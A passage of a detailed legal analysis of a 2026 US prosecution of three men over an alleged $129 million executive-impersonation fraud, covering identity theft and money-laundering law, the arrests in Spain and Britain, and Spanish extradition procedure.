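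A lawyer for one of the three men could build on that warning by arguing that the essential lie was the nonexistent acquisition. On this view, employees paid because they believed a confidential deal needed money, and the names only made the story more credible. Another passage of the script partly supports this argument. In it, the speaker tells the employee that confidentiality matters more than usual because the company being acquired is publicly listed, which is a lie about the deal rather than about who is speaking.

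The argument looks weak where the caller posed as the chief executive. The caller's central lie was "I am your boss", so the deception was about who was giving the order, and prosecutors would not have to rely on the name merely having helped. This is very different from the padded bill in Dubin.

The defence's argument is somewhat stronger where the caller posed as a lawyer. An employee who had never heard of a particular London solicitor probably did not care which solicitor rang, so the defence could say that the profession and the firm's prestige deceived the employee, and that any name would have worked. Prosecutors would answer that the caller still lied about who he was, and that using a real name allowed the lie to hold up if the employee searched for it. The prosecution probably has the stronger argument, particularly if the employee testifies to having looked the lawyer up.

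The Second Circuit applied this limit in *United States v. Omotayo* (2025), overturning the identity theft conviction of a man involved in an email fraud on businesses. He had possessed and sent a counterfeit invoice with a real person's name on it, but the name was not at the crux of the fraud. Either of the two counts could face the same problem if it is based on a supporting document, such as false paperwork for a receiving account, but should be safer if it is based on the calls themselves.

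### Whose identities, and who is responsible for using them

None of the published accounts identifies the people whose identities the two counts concern. The counts may cover one chief executive and one lawyer from the same episode, or two people from different episodes. Prosecutors allege thousands of targets and could presumably have charged many more such counts, so they probably chose two with good evidence. Each count requires proof about the particular person, not just proof that the group habitually impersonated people.

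If one of the two is a solicitor in London, the defence may also argue that the theft took place abroad. But the statute does not limit "another person" to Americans, and the offence is using the identity in relation to a fraud that prosecutors must prove was domestic anyway.

For Hazan and Sheetrit, the bigger issue is whether they are responsible for calls that somebody else may have made. Under *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a person who aids a crime made up of two parts must know about both in advance. A man who knew that his associates cheated companies, but not that they posed as real people to do it, would not be guilty of aiding identity theft. Prosecutors have less to prove under the rule on crimes by fellow conspirators, which covers whatever he could reasonably have foreseen. They might argue that anyone who dealt with this group for months would have foreseen impersonation.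 Whether that is true depends on what the callers told the men who handled the money, and nothing published so far shows what they said.

### Three kinds of laundering that fit the allegations

Section 1956 of the same title of federal law contains several laundering offences. Three of them fit the alleged facts.

| Offence | What the defendant must do | Must the money already be criminal proceeds? |
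|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Carry out a transaction designed, at least in part, to hide the money's nature, location, source, ownership or control | Yes |
| International concealment | Move money into or out of the United States for the same purpose | Yes |
| International promotion | Move money into or out of the United States in order to promote a listed crime, such as wire fraud | No |

The published accounts do not say which of these offences the two laundering counts charge. Bot Mutiny lists a 20-year maximum for each count, which rules out section 1957, a simpler offence of dealing in more than $10,000 of criminal proceeds, with a ten-year maximum. The cryptocurrency was allegedly used to hide the money's source, ownership and control, three of the five attributes listed in the statute, so at least one count probably charges concealment. The other may charge one of the international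 offences, since the money allegedly went to accounts in eight foreign countries, but this is a guess.

To prove laundering, prosecutors must show that the men knew the money came from some kind of felony, but not that they knew it came from wire fraud. Hazan could therefore be innocent of conspiring to defraud anybody but still guilty of laundering if he thought he was handling drug money. He would be innocent of both if he honestly believed that a client was hiding lawful savings from a spouse.

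The conspiracy count, under section 1956(h), punishes an agreement to launder money. The Supreme Court held in *Whitfield v. United States* (2005) that prosecutors do not have to prove anyone took a step to carry out the agreement. Jurors could convict a defendant who agreed to convert the next payment even if the victim's bank then stopped the payment. The count is also useful when several people handled the same money and it is hard to tell who ordered which transfer.

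### Where the fraud ends and the laundering begins

Suppose someone posing as a lawyer tricks an employee of an Ohio manufacturer into wiring $3 million to a shell company's account in Lisbon. The next morning, someone else in the group sends the money to a second account in Bratislava. A third person uses it to buy cryptocurrency on an exchange in Dubai, moves the coins through a series of digital wallets, and sends the others their shares.

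The payment from Ohio to Lisbon is the fraud. It cannot ordinarily be concealment laundering as well, even if the shell company's name hides who is behind the account, because the money belongs to the manufacturer until the group controls it. The money becomes criminal proceeds when it arrives in Lisbon. After that, transferring it to Bratislava or buying cryptocurrency with it can be laundering if the person who does so knows it came from a crime and is trying to disguise it.

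The international promotion offence does not require proceeds, so the payment from Ohio could be both the fraud and a laundering offence. In *United States v. Piervinanzi* (1994), the Second Circuit upheld laundering convictions over plans to trick New York banks into wiring money to accounts abroad. The defence had argued that the transfers were simply the bank fraud itself. The judges replied that Congress had not required earlier proceeds for this offence, and that sending the money overseas helped the fraud to succeed. A defendant in the present case could raise the same objection, and it would have some merit, but trial judges in Manhattan have to follow *Piervinanzi*.

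Using cryptocurrency makes little difference to this analysis. In 2014, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled in the case against Ross Ulbricht, the founder of the online drug market Silk Road, that the laundering statute covers Bitcoin transactions. Prosecutors still have to trace the coins back to a victim's payment. Tracing would take more work if someone had mixed the $3 million with other customers' money in Bratislava, but the mixing could itself be evidence of an attempt to hide the source.

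### Hiding money is not always laundering

The most useful precedent for someone accused of concealment is *Cuellar v. United States* (2008). Police in Texas stopped Humberto Cuellar as he drove towards Mexico and found about $81,000 in a secret compartment under the car's floor. Somebody had wrapped the cash in plastic and spread animal hair over the area, apparently to mask the smell. Prosecutors charged him with international concealment, and he had obviously concealed the money.

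The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Cuellar's conviction. The statute requires that the purpose of transporting the money be to hide something about it, such as its source or ownership. Cuellar had hidden the cash to get it to Mexico, but the Court wrote that "how one moves the money is distinct from why one moves the money". Hiding the cash during the trip did not by itself prove that the purpose of the trip was to disguise the money.

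The Second Circuit applied the rule a year later in *United States v. Ness*, overturning the laundering convictions of a man whose armoured-car business had secretly carried millions of dollars for drug dealers. He had used coded language and furtive meetings, but the judges thought these showed how he moved the money and did not prove that the purpose of moving it was to disguise its source. A professional who discreetly carries criminals' money can therefore escape a concealment charge, which is relevant to Hazan's alleged boasts about his trade.

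His lawyers could argue that cryptocurrency, like the car, was a way to move money. It crosses borders in minutes, and a group with members in Spain, Britain and perhaps elsewhere needed some way to divide the takings. The Jerusalem Post reports that the conspirators allegedly converted the money before distributing it among themselves, which fits this explanation. The defence might add that most cryptocurrencies keep a permanent public record of every transfer, which makes them an unlikely choice for anyone trying to hide a trail.

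The prosecution has more evidence than it had against Cuellar, who was only carrying banknotes from one place to another. Converting a bank balance into cryptocurrency changes the form of the money and moves it from an account with a named holder to a wallet that need not be in anyone's name. The members could also have received their shares by ordinary bank transfer. Conversion alone may still leave room for doubt, so a careful prosecutor would want evidence of the reasons for it, such as false invoices, accounts in other people's names, or repeated transfers between wallets with no commercial purpose. The size of the fee could also help. If the callers gave up a large part of the takings for a service that a lawful exchange sells for a small commission, they were probably paying for concealment.

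*Cuellar* limits only the concealment offences. On a charge of international promotion, prosecutors do not have to show that anyone wanted to hide anything.

### Laundering by foreigners outside the United States

Unlike the wire fraud statute, section 1956 has an explicit rule about conduct abroad. It applies to American citizens anywhere, but to foreigners only if part of their conduct takes place in the United States. In either case, the transactions must involve more than $10,000, which the amounts here easily exceed. None of the published accounts describes any of the three as an American citizen, so the laundering counts probably depend on part of the conduct having taken place in the United States.

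In the Ohio example, the payment to Lisbon started in the United States, so a charge of international promotion would have a clear American element. A charge based only on the later steps would be hard to sustain. If a man in Spain moved money from Lisbon to Bratislava and then bought coins in Dubai, he acted entirely abroad, and it is not enough that the money once belonged to an American company.

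This is why the alleged receiving accounts in the United States may matter more than the others. If the manufacturer had paid into an account in Miami, the fraud would have succeeded there. Sending the money on to Lisbon would then move criminal proceeds out of the country, and that would be international concealment if the purpose was to disguise them. Prosecutors could also look for a cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, or for transfers between foreign accounts that passed through New York because they were in dollars.

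That last connection is the easiest to challenge. The defence could argue that the banks chose the route and that the defendant did nothing in New York. Jurors may also be sceptical. In 2019 a federal jury in Brooklyn acquitted Jean Boustani, a Lebanese salesman accused of conspiring to commit fraud and money laundering over loans to Mozambique, even though payments had passed through New York banks. Some jurors said afterwards that they had seen too little connection with the district.

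The conspiracy count has the same territorial limit in principle, but prosecutors can meet it more easily because they can rely on the whole agreement. If the men agreed to launder whatever money came in, and some of it came into American accounts, a defendant who handled only the European transfers could still be guilty.

The $11.6 million from the British financial technology company raises another problem, because the money must come from a crime on the statute's list. If American wires were not a core part of that fraud, it was not a wire fraud under US law, and prosecutors would need another listed crime. The list includes fraud against a foreign bank if at least part of the laundering transaction takes place in the United States, but it does not plainly include fraud against other foreign companies. Some financial technology companies hold banking licences, but prosecutors have not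 said whether this one does.

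## The arrests in Spain and Britain

A federal court may not begin a criminal trial without the defendant present, so the men must be in New York before a jury can hear these charges. For now the case depends on three arrests that Spanish and British police made between June and September 2026.

### Dates, places and custody

The U.S. Department of Justice dates the arrests in Spain to 17 June for Soall and 5 August for Hazan, and Sheetrit's arrest in Britain to 7 September. The Jerusalem Post reports that Spanish police arrested Soall on 17 July and Hazan on 7 September. It also gives 7 September for Sheetrit, so its writer may have copied his date to Hazan, and July may be an error for June. ABC News puts the Spanish arrests in June and August, and the Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il repeats all three official dates in *В США двух израильтян обвиняют в мошенничестве на $129 млн*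 (2026). Both rely on the prosecutors, so they do not independently confirm the dates, but the prosecutors are in the best position to know.

Neither the announcement nor the coverage specifies where in Spain or Britain the arrests took place. Prosecutors describe Soall as "of Marbella", so Spain's south coast is a reasonable guess for his arrest, but it is unconfirmed. Law360 reports that one man faces extradition from London, but police could have arrested Sheetrit elsewhere, because every extradition case in England and Wales starts at Westminster Magistrates' Court in London. Similarly, the National Court in Madrid handles extradition cases from all over Spain.

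It is also unclear whether the men are in jail. Rivera (2026), on the news site Infobae, describes all three as "detenidos" in Europe, a Spanish word that can mean either arrested or held. Greig's statement that British authorities detained Sheetrit is just as ambiguous. Neither writer mentions a judge's decision on custody or bail, and none of these accounts gives a hearing date. CBS News reports that Soall and Sheetrit had lawyers by the time of the announcement, which would fit with court proceedings already under way.

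Judges in both countries can release someone who is fighting extradition, usually on conditions such as handing over a passport. British judges start from a presumption in favour of bail if the person is accused but not convicted. Sheetrit would still have a hard time getting bail, because prosecutors link him to Israel and the Emirates, not Britain, and allege that he helped to move millions of dollars across borders.

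### How an American charge leads to an arrest in Europe

FBI agents have no power to arrest anyone in Spain or Britain. Local police must make the arrest, and they need a legal basis under their own country's law. The process normally begins with a charge in the United States and a warrant from an American judge.

The charge can be a complaint instead of an indictment. A complaint is a sworn statement in which an agent sets out the evidence, and a judge approves it without a grand jury. Prosecutors had charged an Algerian man named Belmili by complaint when Spain extradited him over an alleged black-market fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Police could therefore have arrested Soall in June even if no grand jury had yet indicted him.

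The case number that Brinsa gives, 168, suggests that a grand jury had already indicted somebody by then. Clerks at the Manhattan court number criminal cases in order each year, and Luigi Mangione's federal indictment in mid-April 2025 was number 176. If the pace was similar in 2026, the first indictment under number 168 would date from that spring, well before Soall's arrest. It may not have named him, since prosecutors could have added defendants, counts or both in the later versions.

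Prosecutors in Manhattan then have to go through the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) called this office the government's "central authority in criminal matters" when it announced that the office had helped Germany have five fugitives arrested in the United States. To arrange an arrest abroad, the office contacts the foreign justice or interior ministry, or uses Interpol, through which national police forces exchange information.

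An Interpol red notice is a request to police around the world to find and arrest a person pending extradition. It is not an arrest warrant, and each country decides what legal force it has. A notice is most useful when nobody knows where the suspect will go next, and many of the resulting arrests happen at airports, where officers check passports against police databases. British police used a red notice to arrest Amit Forlit, whom the United States had charged with wire fraud and conspiracy to hack computers, as he tried to travel to Israel, according to EU Reporter's *Alleged Azima hacker arrested in London* (2024). Spanish police arrested Tyler Buchanan, an alleged member of the Scattered Spider hacking group, on an FBI warrant as he tried to board a flight to Italy at the airport in Palma de Mallorca, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

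After an arrest, Spanish police must bring the person before a judge of the National Court within 24 hours, and the judge decides whether to hold him. In Britain, a judge can issue an arrest warrant at the Americans' request. Since the end of 2020, British police have also been able to arrest someone for a serious offence without a warrant if the National Crime Agency has certified a request from the United States or one of a few other trusted countries. They must then bring him before a judge, normally within 24 hours. NJTODAY.NEWS reports that the agency helped the FBI with this case, which would be consistent with an arrest by either route.

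None of the published accounts says whether there was a red notice for any of the three, or how police found them.

### Why prosecutors keep charges secret

When a group's members are in several countries, police can try to arrest them all on the same day. In the German case, they did this, with US marshals making their arrests while police carried out arrests or searches in nine other countries. The three arrests in the $129 million case took place over 82 days.

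Arrests spread out like this are a common reason to keep an indictment sealed, because suspects who do not know about the charges may keep travelling. If prosecutors had published the charges on the day of Soall's arrest, Hazan and Sheetrit could have seen their names and stayed in countries unlikely to hand them over. The federal rule on sealing allows disclosures needed to carry out a warrant, so American officials can tell foreign police about a charge while keeping it from the public.

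This secrecy is imperfect. Police have to tell an arrested man why they are holding him, and his lawyer will want to see the American allegations. His associates may also notice that he has stopped answering his phone. After 17 June, anyone who worked with Soall could have guessed he was in trouble. Sealing can still hide who else the grand jury has charged.

Prosecutors have not said that this was their reason for secrecy, and it would not explain why the indictment stayed sealed for 59 days after Sheetrit's arrest. They may have been looking for some of the unidentified co-conspirators or finishing the extradition papers. The grand jury also may not have approved the final version until the autumn.

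### Arresting first or sending the papers first

American officials can ask for an arrest by sending the full extradition request and waiting for local police to act on it, or they can ask for a provisional arrest, which is an urgent arrest made before the full request arrives.

A full extradition request includes the charge, the American warrant, the text of the relevant laws, information identifying the person, and a prosecutor's sworn account of the case. Officials must translate requests to Spain into Spanish. Preparing a request can take weeks or months, and it then passes through several offices. In Spain, the government decides whether a request may go on to the National Court. *Spain advances US extradition of millionaire accused of funneling $7.5M to Hamas* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the government allowed one to proceed in September 2026 despite objections from left-wing parties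 in the governing coalition.

A request for provisional arrest can be a few pages long. It describes the person and the alleged crime, confirms that an American warrant exists, and says that the full request will follow. The treaties allow provisional arrest only in urgent cases, usually because the person might leave. The arrest starts a deadline for the full request, so prosecutors have to be fairly sure that they can finish it in time.

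Soall apparently had a home in Spain, so either method could have worked for him. Provisional arrest looks more likely for the other two, because prosecutors do not describe either man as living in the country where police arrested him. If they were only visiting, they might have left while officials were translating documents. But it is not public whether any of the three arrests was provisional. The Justice Department says only that the extradition requests are pending, which could mean either that the files are complete or that it sent urgent requests with more documents to follow.

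### The deadlines after a provisional arrest

Under the extradition treaty between the United States and Spain, signed in 1970 and amended several times since, the full request must arrive within 45 days of a provisional arrest. Spain's own extradition law sets a limit of 40 days, but the treaty takes precedence.

The treaty with Britain, signed in 2003, allows 60 days. In American cases, British law requires the court to receive the papers within 65 days, counting the day of the arrest as the first. The extra days give the Home Office time to certify the request and pass it on. Under both treaties, American officials can meet the deadline by delivering the file to the Spanish or British embassy in Washington.

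If all three arrests were provisional, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| | Soall | Hazan | Sheetrit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 17 June | 5 August | 7 September |
| Deadline under the treaty | 1 August | 19 September | 6 November |
| Deadline under national law | 27 July | 14 September | 10 November |
| Days from arrest to announcement | 141 | 92 | 59 |

Both Spanish deadlines had passed long before the announcement on 5 November. If those arrests were provisional, the United States must have either sent its full requests by the deadlines or lost the right to keep the men in custody under the urgent procedure. It is more likely that it sent them, since the department described the requests for both men as pending and did not mention any release. The Jerusalem Post's dates would move the deadlines to 31 August and 22 October, still before the announcement.

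The announcement came one day before the treaty deadline for Sheetrit. This may be a coincidence, but if prosecutors waited to publish the charges until his file was ready, the timing would be a small sign that his arrest was provisional. The NJTODAY.NEWS article appeared the day after the later British deadline and still described the request for his extradition as pending. However, that description came from the prosecutors' announcement of 5 November, so it does not show that the papers arrived.

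If the United States missed the deadline for its full request, a Spanish judge would have to release the person arrested, and a British judge would have to discharge him. Under both treaties, the United States could still send the request later and ask for another arrest, but by then he might have left the country. Hazan could have flown home to Israel, where different rules would have applied to the American request.

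### If the men had been in Israel or the Emirates

Israel has had an extradition treaty with the United States since the 1960s, and it extradites its own citizens. In 2016, for example, it sent Gery Shalon and Ziv Orenstein to Manhattan to face charges in a hacking and fraud case involving JPMorgan Chase.

The main complication is where a convicted person serves the sentence. Israeli law used to prevent the extradition of citizens. In 1999 its Supreme Court refused to extradite Samuel Sheinbein, a teenager from Maryland who had fled to Israel after a killing and held citizenship through his father. The refusal angered American politicians, and Israel changed its law. It can now extradite a citizen who was living in Israel at the time of the alleged crime, but only for trial, and only if the other country promises to let him return to serve any prison sentence. He can waive the right to return.

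Hazan might have qualified under the Israeli rule. Prosecutors describe him as being of Israel, and Edelson found British company records that list a Tel Aviv address for him at a business registered in 2020 and dissolved in 2021. Those records predate the alleged fraud, so an Israeli court would have wanted better evidence of where he was living from 2024. Sheetrit's position would have been weaker if he was living in the Emirates then, because citizenship alone is not enough. Neither man can use this rule to insist on serving an American sentence in Israel if he is extradited from Spain or Britain.

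Seeking an arrest in the United Arab Emirates would have been less predictable because, as of 2025, the country had no extradition treaty with the United States. Emirati law allows extradition without a treaty, but no agreement would have required the authorities to consider an American request or set a timetable for doing so.

The Emirates have still chosen to hand over some fraud suspects. In 2020, police in Dubai arrested Ramon Abbas, a Nigerian social media celebrity known as Hushpuppi, who took part in email frauds against companies. The authorities expelled him within weeks, and the FBI flew him to the United States. Expulsion can be much faster than extradition because it treats the person as an unwanted foreigner and skips the extradition hearing. But in 2023 the Emirates refused South Africa's request to extradite two of the Gupta brothers, businessmen accused of corruption, even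 though those two countries did have an extradition treaty.

Sheetrit was more likely a resident of the UAE than a citizen, so the constitutional ban on extraditing Emirati citizens would not have protected him. The Jerusalem Post calls him a dual Israeli-Emirati national, but foreigners who settle in the UAE rarely become citizens.

Prosecutors can avoid these problems if a suspect travels. The U.S. Department of Justice says Spanish authorities helped secure the arrest and extradition of Shalev, a Dubai resident whom prosecutors in Connecticut had charged with fraud, money laundering and two counts of aggravated identity theft.

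## Extraditing Soall and Hazan from Spain

Spain's government and its courts must both approve an extradition. The government reviews the request first, the National Court (Audiencia Nacional) in Madrid then rules on whether the law allows it, and the government makes the final decision. A month after the U.S. Department of Justice described the requests for Soall and Hazan as pending, there was no public sign that Spain had ruled on either request or that either man had arrived in New York.

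Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE), publishes the two main legal texts. The statute is BOE's *Ley 4/1985, de 21 de marzo, de Extradición Pasiva* (1985), which is called "passive" because it covers requests that Spain receives. The treaty with the United States, as adapted to a later agreement between the US and the European Union, is in BOE's *Instrumento previsto en el artículo 3(2) del Acuerdo de Extradición* (2010). The treaty prevails over the statute where they conflict.

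### The government's first decision

Once the American request reaches the Ministry of Justice, officials have eight days to recommend whether the case should go to court. The cabinet then has 15 days to decide. If it does nothing, the ministry has three more days to decide in its place. Officials check that the alleged crimes are serious enough and that no ground for refusal, such as a political offence, obviously applies. The wanted man has no hearing at this stage, and a refusal would set him free.

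Cabinet approval for an extradition request to go to court is close to a formality in an ordinary fraud case. One exception was the request for James "Fergie" Cox Chambers, which divided the governing coalition in September 2026. Chambers is a wealthy American donor to pro-Palestinian causes whom the United States accuses of money laundering and public disorder offences. Police arrested him in Ibiza on 10 July, according to laSexta's *La Audiencia Nacional mantiene en prisión al filántropo Chambers Jr* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Spain allows US extradition case against pro-Palestinian donor to proceed* (2026) reports that the cabinet let his case go to court on 22 September, so 74 days passed before a court could begin to consider the request. The public allegations against Soall and Hazan have no comparable political side.

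The statute limits detention after a provisional arrest to 40 days, but allows another 40 once the full request arrives so that the government has time to decide. If the arrests of Soall and Hazan were provisional and both men were still in jail on 5 November, the cabinet had probably approved Soall's case by early September and Hazan's by late October, and both requests would already have been at the National Court when prosecutors in Manhattan announced the charges. This is an inference, because it is not public whether either man is in custody.

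### Consenting or contesting

An investigating judge at the National Court takes over next. The wanted man appears with a lawyer and, if needed, an interpreter, and a Spanish prosecutor takes part. The judge confirms the man's identity and asks whether he consents to extradition or opposes it, and why.

If he consents and there is no legal obstacle, the judge can approve the request immediately. Article 16 bis of the treaty, in BOE's *Instrumento de ratificación del Tratado de Extradición* (1971), then lets Spain hand him over without the full set of American documents. He may also waive specialty, the rule that limits the trial to the offences for which Spain surrendered him, but he does not have to, and a careful lawyer would normally advise against it.

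Spain makes surrender conditional on the United States counting time in Spanish custody towards any sentence. A defendant who expects a conviction and a long prison term therefore loses little by spending a year of it in Madrid while he contests extradition. The delay may still hurt him, because prosecutors usually offer the best deals to the first member of a group who cooperates, and the two other defendants or any of an unknown number of associates could do so before him. A defendant who expects an acquittal also has a reason to go quickly, since he would not get back the year spent in custody.

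If he contests extradition, the judge decides whether to hold him or release him on conditions, and sends the case to the court's criminal chamber. The judge can also ask for more information about his identity or the basis of the request, due within 30 days at most.

### The hearing and the appeal

A panel of judges from the criminal chamber hears the case. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer each have three days to review the file. The court then schedules the hearing for a date within the following 15 days, and the judges have three days after the hearing to rule. The United States may send a representative if the court agrees.

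At the extradition hearing, the wanted man can speak, but the judges admit evidence only on whether the request meets the conditions in the treaty and the statute, not on whether he is guilty. Soall could argue that he is not the person named in the American warrant, but he could not call a voice expert to show that somebody else made the calls. The American file must contain information that would justify charging him if the crime had happened in Spain, and the judges may refuse extradition if the arrest warrant is manifestly unfounded. An indictment backed by bank records and messages should meet these requirements fairly easily.

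Errors in the paperwork can still delay an extradition. In October, the National Court kept Chambers in jail as a serious flight risk. It was due to consider his extradition on 13 November, according to Público's *La Audiencia estudiará el 13 de noviembre la extradición a EEUU* (2026). A week later, it had postponed its decision and released him, after the US Justice Department admitted "substantial and involuntary errors" in its Spanish translation of the documents, according to Público's *La Audiencia Nacional deja en libertad a 'Fergie' Chambers* (2026).

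The mistake got Chambers out of jail after 133 days, but it did not end his case. El Español's *España pone en libertad al hijo de la décima fortuna de EEUU* (2026) reports that he had to hand in his passport, give the court an address and stay in Spain. Spanish prosecutors still supported his extradition, according to El Plural's *La Audiencia Nacional deja en libertad al activista propalestino Fergie Chambers* (2026). Lawyers for Soall and Hazan have presumably noticed and will check the translations in their own cases. The treaty provides for a prisoner's release if the United States does not supply adequate extra information on time, but it also allows the United States to submit a new request.

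Either side can appeal to the full criminal chamber, and no judge who made the first ruling may draft the second. Hugo Carvajal, a former head of Venezuelan military intelligence whom prosecutors in Manhattan had charged with drug trafficking, won before the panel in September 2019 and was released. The full chamber reversed the decision in November, but by then he had disappeared. Spanish police found him in a Madrid flat in September 2021. He kept contesting his extradition in the Spanish courts and at the European Court of Human Rights until Spain extradited him in July 2023.

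His case shows the risk judges take when they release someone. Hazan's lawyers will have more trouble than Soall's persuading a judge that their client would come back for the hearing, because Soall appears to have a home in Spain and Hazan has no known home there. Sheetrit likewise has no known home in Britain, where police arrested him.

### The government's second decision and the handover

The government cannot overrule a court's final refusal to extradite, but it can refuse an extradition the court has approved, on grounds of reciprocity, security, public order or other essential Spanish interests. The statute allows no appeal against the government's decision and sets no deadline for it.

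Such a refusal would be surprising. Spain's treaty with the United States requires it to extradite people who meet the conditions, and ministers have no obvious reason to break it in a case of alleged theft from hospitals and a pet food company. Spain had a general election on 29 November 2026, so the ministers who make the final decision may not be the ones who made the first, which could cause some delay.

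The two countries then agree on a date and place, and Spanish officers hand the man over. If the Americans don't collect him, Spain may release him after 15 days and must release him after 30, and it can refuse a second request for the same crime. Spain can also give the United States documents, money or other property that police took from him. The treaty allows Spain to hand over evidence even if the man has escaped or died, which could matter to the Manhattan prosecutors if Spanish police found phones or laptops in Soall's home.

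### If Soall is Spanish

Soall's nationality could determine whether he stands trial in New York. Greig and The Jerusalem Post report that he is Spanish, but prosecutors have not confirmed it. A home in Marbella is weak evidence, since thousands of British people live on that coast without becoming Spanish. Foreigners generally need ten years of legal residence before they can apply for citizenship. If Soall is Spanish, having a Spanish parent would be a simpler explanation than naturalisation.

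The National Court must decide for itself whether someone is Spanish, applying Spanish law to the circumstances on the day it rules. A Spaniard who also holds another nationality still counts as Spanish for this purpose. Soall could not avoid extradition by acquiring Spanish nationality now, because the statute disregards nationality obtained fraudulently to block an extradition.

If he is Spanish, article IV of the treaty takes precedence over article 3 of the statute, which bars extraditing Spaniards. Under article IV, neither country has to surrender its own nationals, but the competent Spanish authority may do so if it thinks this proper and Spanish law does not prohibit it.

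This is circular, because the treaty permits surrender unless Spanish law forbids it, and Spanish law forbids it unless a treaty provides otherwise. Soall's lawyers would say that the negotiators deliberately left the matter to Spanish law, which forbids surrender. The prosecution would reply that this reading gives Spain a power to surrender its nationals that it can never use. People don't usually negotiate such a power. On that reading, Spain might well have been unable to use it from the start, because the statute's preamble describes the exception for nationals as kept from Spain's earlier law, which dates from 1958, twelve years before the treaty.

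The defence reading still seems closer to the wording. Spain has also removed the nationality obstacle by agreement before. In a 2003 exchange of letters, Spain and Ireland agreed that neither would refuse an extradition because of nationality (BOE, *Bescanvi de notes de 13 i 21 de febrer de 2003*, 2003). The treaty with the United States contains no such promise.

Spain's Constitutional Court ruled in 2000, in a case about a Spaniard wanted in Italy, that citizens have no fundamental right to avoid extradition. The ruling gives the prosecution only limited help, because Italy made its request under a European convention that lets each country refuse to surrender its nationals but lacks the American treaty's extra condition about domestic law.

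In 2015 the National Court refused to extradite Javier Martín-Artajo, a Spaniard, to the United States, partly because of his nationality. He was a manager at JPMorgan Chase in London when traders there lost about $6 billion in 2012, and prosecutors in the Southern District of New York had charged him with wire fraud and other crimes for allegedly hiding part of the losses. Because he had worked in London, his link to the United States was weaker than that of someone who telephoned an employee in Missouri. The prosecutors dropped the charges in 2017 after losing confidence in their main witness.

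Two years after the Martín-Artajo ruling, the court refused to extradite Rodrigo Tacla Durán, a lawyer with Spanish and Brazilian nationality, to Brazil, partly because Brazil does not extradite its own citizens. The same reciprocity argument would favor extraditing Soall. Spain could expect the US to surrender American citizens in return, because a US statute lets the Secretary of State do so even when a treaty does not require it.

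A Spanish passport would give Soall a serious chance of staying in Spain, probably a better one than any other objection open to him, although two refusals to extradite, one of them to a different country, do not establish a settled rule. It isn't clear that he could waive this objection by consenting to extradition, because the judge can approve a voluntary extradition only if there is no legal obstacle.

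If Spain refuses to extradite Soall solely because of nationality, Soall could still be prosecuted there, since the treaty requires Spain to pass the case to its own prosecutors if the United States asks. Spanish law generally punishes fraud of more than €250,000 with four to eight years in prison, and money laundering with up to six. Both are far below the theoretical maximum of 104 years in Manhattan. American officials might not ask for a Spanish prosecution, because they would have to give their evidence to a foreign prosecutor and accept the result. Soall would then be free in Spain but unable to travel safely, because the American warrant would remain in force.

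A possible compromise is to let Soall serve any US sentence in Spain. Spain and the United States both belong to a Council of Europe convention that allows such transfers. If Soall were extradited, convicted and still a Spanish national, he could ask to return, but both governments would have to agree.

### Why Hazan stands differently

Article IV protects only nationals of the country that receives the request. It therefore does not help Hazan if, as reported, he is Israeli and not also Spanish, or Soall if he turns out to be only British.

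Spain regularly extradites foreigners to the United States to face charges of financial crime. In January 2026 it surrendered Saul Shalev, who has American and Israeli nationality. The IRS's *CEO of company that owned rights to notorious drug lord’s name extradited* (2025) reports that Olof Gustafsson, a Swede, arrived in Los Angeles from Spain in March 2025 to face 115 counts. He allegedly used the name of the late drug trafficker Pablo Escobar to sell phones and flamethrowers that he never delivered. Spain also extradited Ortega, a Nicaraguan. The U.S. Department of Justice says he and others posed as bank staff to get into companies' accounts, then used an international network of launderers to collect the money.

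Hazan has one argument specifically available to foreigners, because Article 3 also forbids extraditing them for crimes that Spanish courts have jurisdiction to try. Those courts generally treat a crime as committed wherever any part of it happened, so a call from Marbella, or a transfer out of one of the alleged receiving accounts in Spain, could give them jurisdiction over part of the case. Soall could make the same argument, with the advantage that prosecutors say he was in Marbella.

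The treaty again protects the accused less than the statute does. It bars extradition only if Spain is already prosecuting the man for the same offence or has already tried him for it. No Spanish prosecution of either man is public. The National Police helped the FBI with the American case, but that does not amount to opening a Spanish one. A Spanish case over the same calls and transfers could block the extradition. An unrelated case would have less effect, because Spain could postpone the surrender or temporarily hand the man over to the United States for trial.

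The defence may also point out that much of the alleged laundering happened outside both Spain and the United States. Spain may grant extradition for a crime committed outside the United States if Spanish law would punish similar conduct outside Spain. Spanish money laundering law does cover conduct abroad, so this argument would probably not help Hazan much. Under the treaty, there should also be no other country with a stronger territorial claim seeking him with an equal chance of success. Britain might have such a claim over the $11.6 million taken from the financial technology company, but there is no sign that it has requested his extradition.

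### Dual criminality, long sentences and prison conditions

Extradition requires that the conduct be punishable in both countries by more than a year in prison. The two countries can classify the crime differently, and American law can require additional elements, such as a wire communication that crosses a state line. Spain punishes fraud, conspiracy to commit fraud, and money laundering, so five of the seven counts should meet this requirement with little dispute.

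Spain is less certain to grant extradition on the two counts of aggravated identity theft. Its nearest offence is usurping another person's civil status, which its courts usually reserve for people who take over someone's identity lastingly, rather than impersonate them in a few telephone calls. Prosecutors could answer that posing as a chief executive was part of the fraud and is punishable as fraud. If the judges disagreed, they could refuse these two counts and approve the others, and the trial in Manhattan would go ahead without the identity theft charges. The Shalev indictment also contained two counts of aggravated identity theft, and Spain still surrendered him, although it is not public whether it approved every count.

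The possible length of an American sentence will probably come up as well. The statute requires a guarantee against inhuman or degrading treatment, and when someone faces life imprisonment, Spanish courts commonly insist that the sentence must not inevitably last until death. None of the seven counts carries a life sentence, but Soall is 41 and Hazan is 54, so their lawyers can fairly argue that 104 years would amount to one.

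A Spanish judge is unlikely to accept that Soall and Hazan would actually receive 104 years. When Carvajal complained to the court in Strasbourg that he could die in an American prison, the judges rejected the complaint in 2023 because he had not shown a real risk of life without parole. Gustafsson's case shows how far an actual sentence can fall below the maximum. Thirteen of his 115 counts were for mail fraud, wire fraud or conspiracy to commit them, and at 20 years each, those counts alone carried a combined maximum of 260 years. *CEO who used name of Colombian drug lord Pablo Escobar* (Asperin, 2026) reports that he received four years. Soall and Hazan can expect longer sentences than that if convicted, since Gustafsson had to repay only $1.3 million, about one per cent of the alleged loss in their case.

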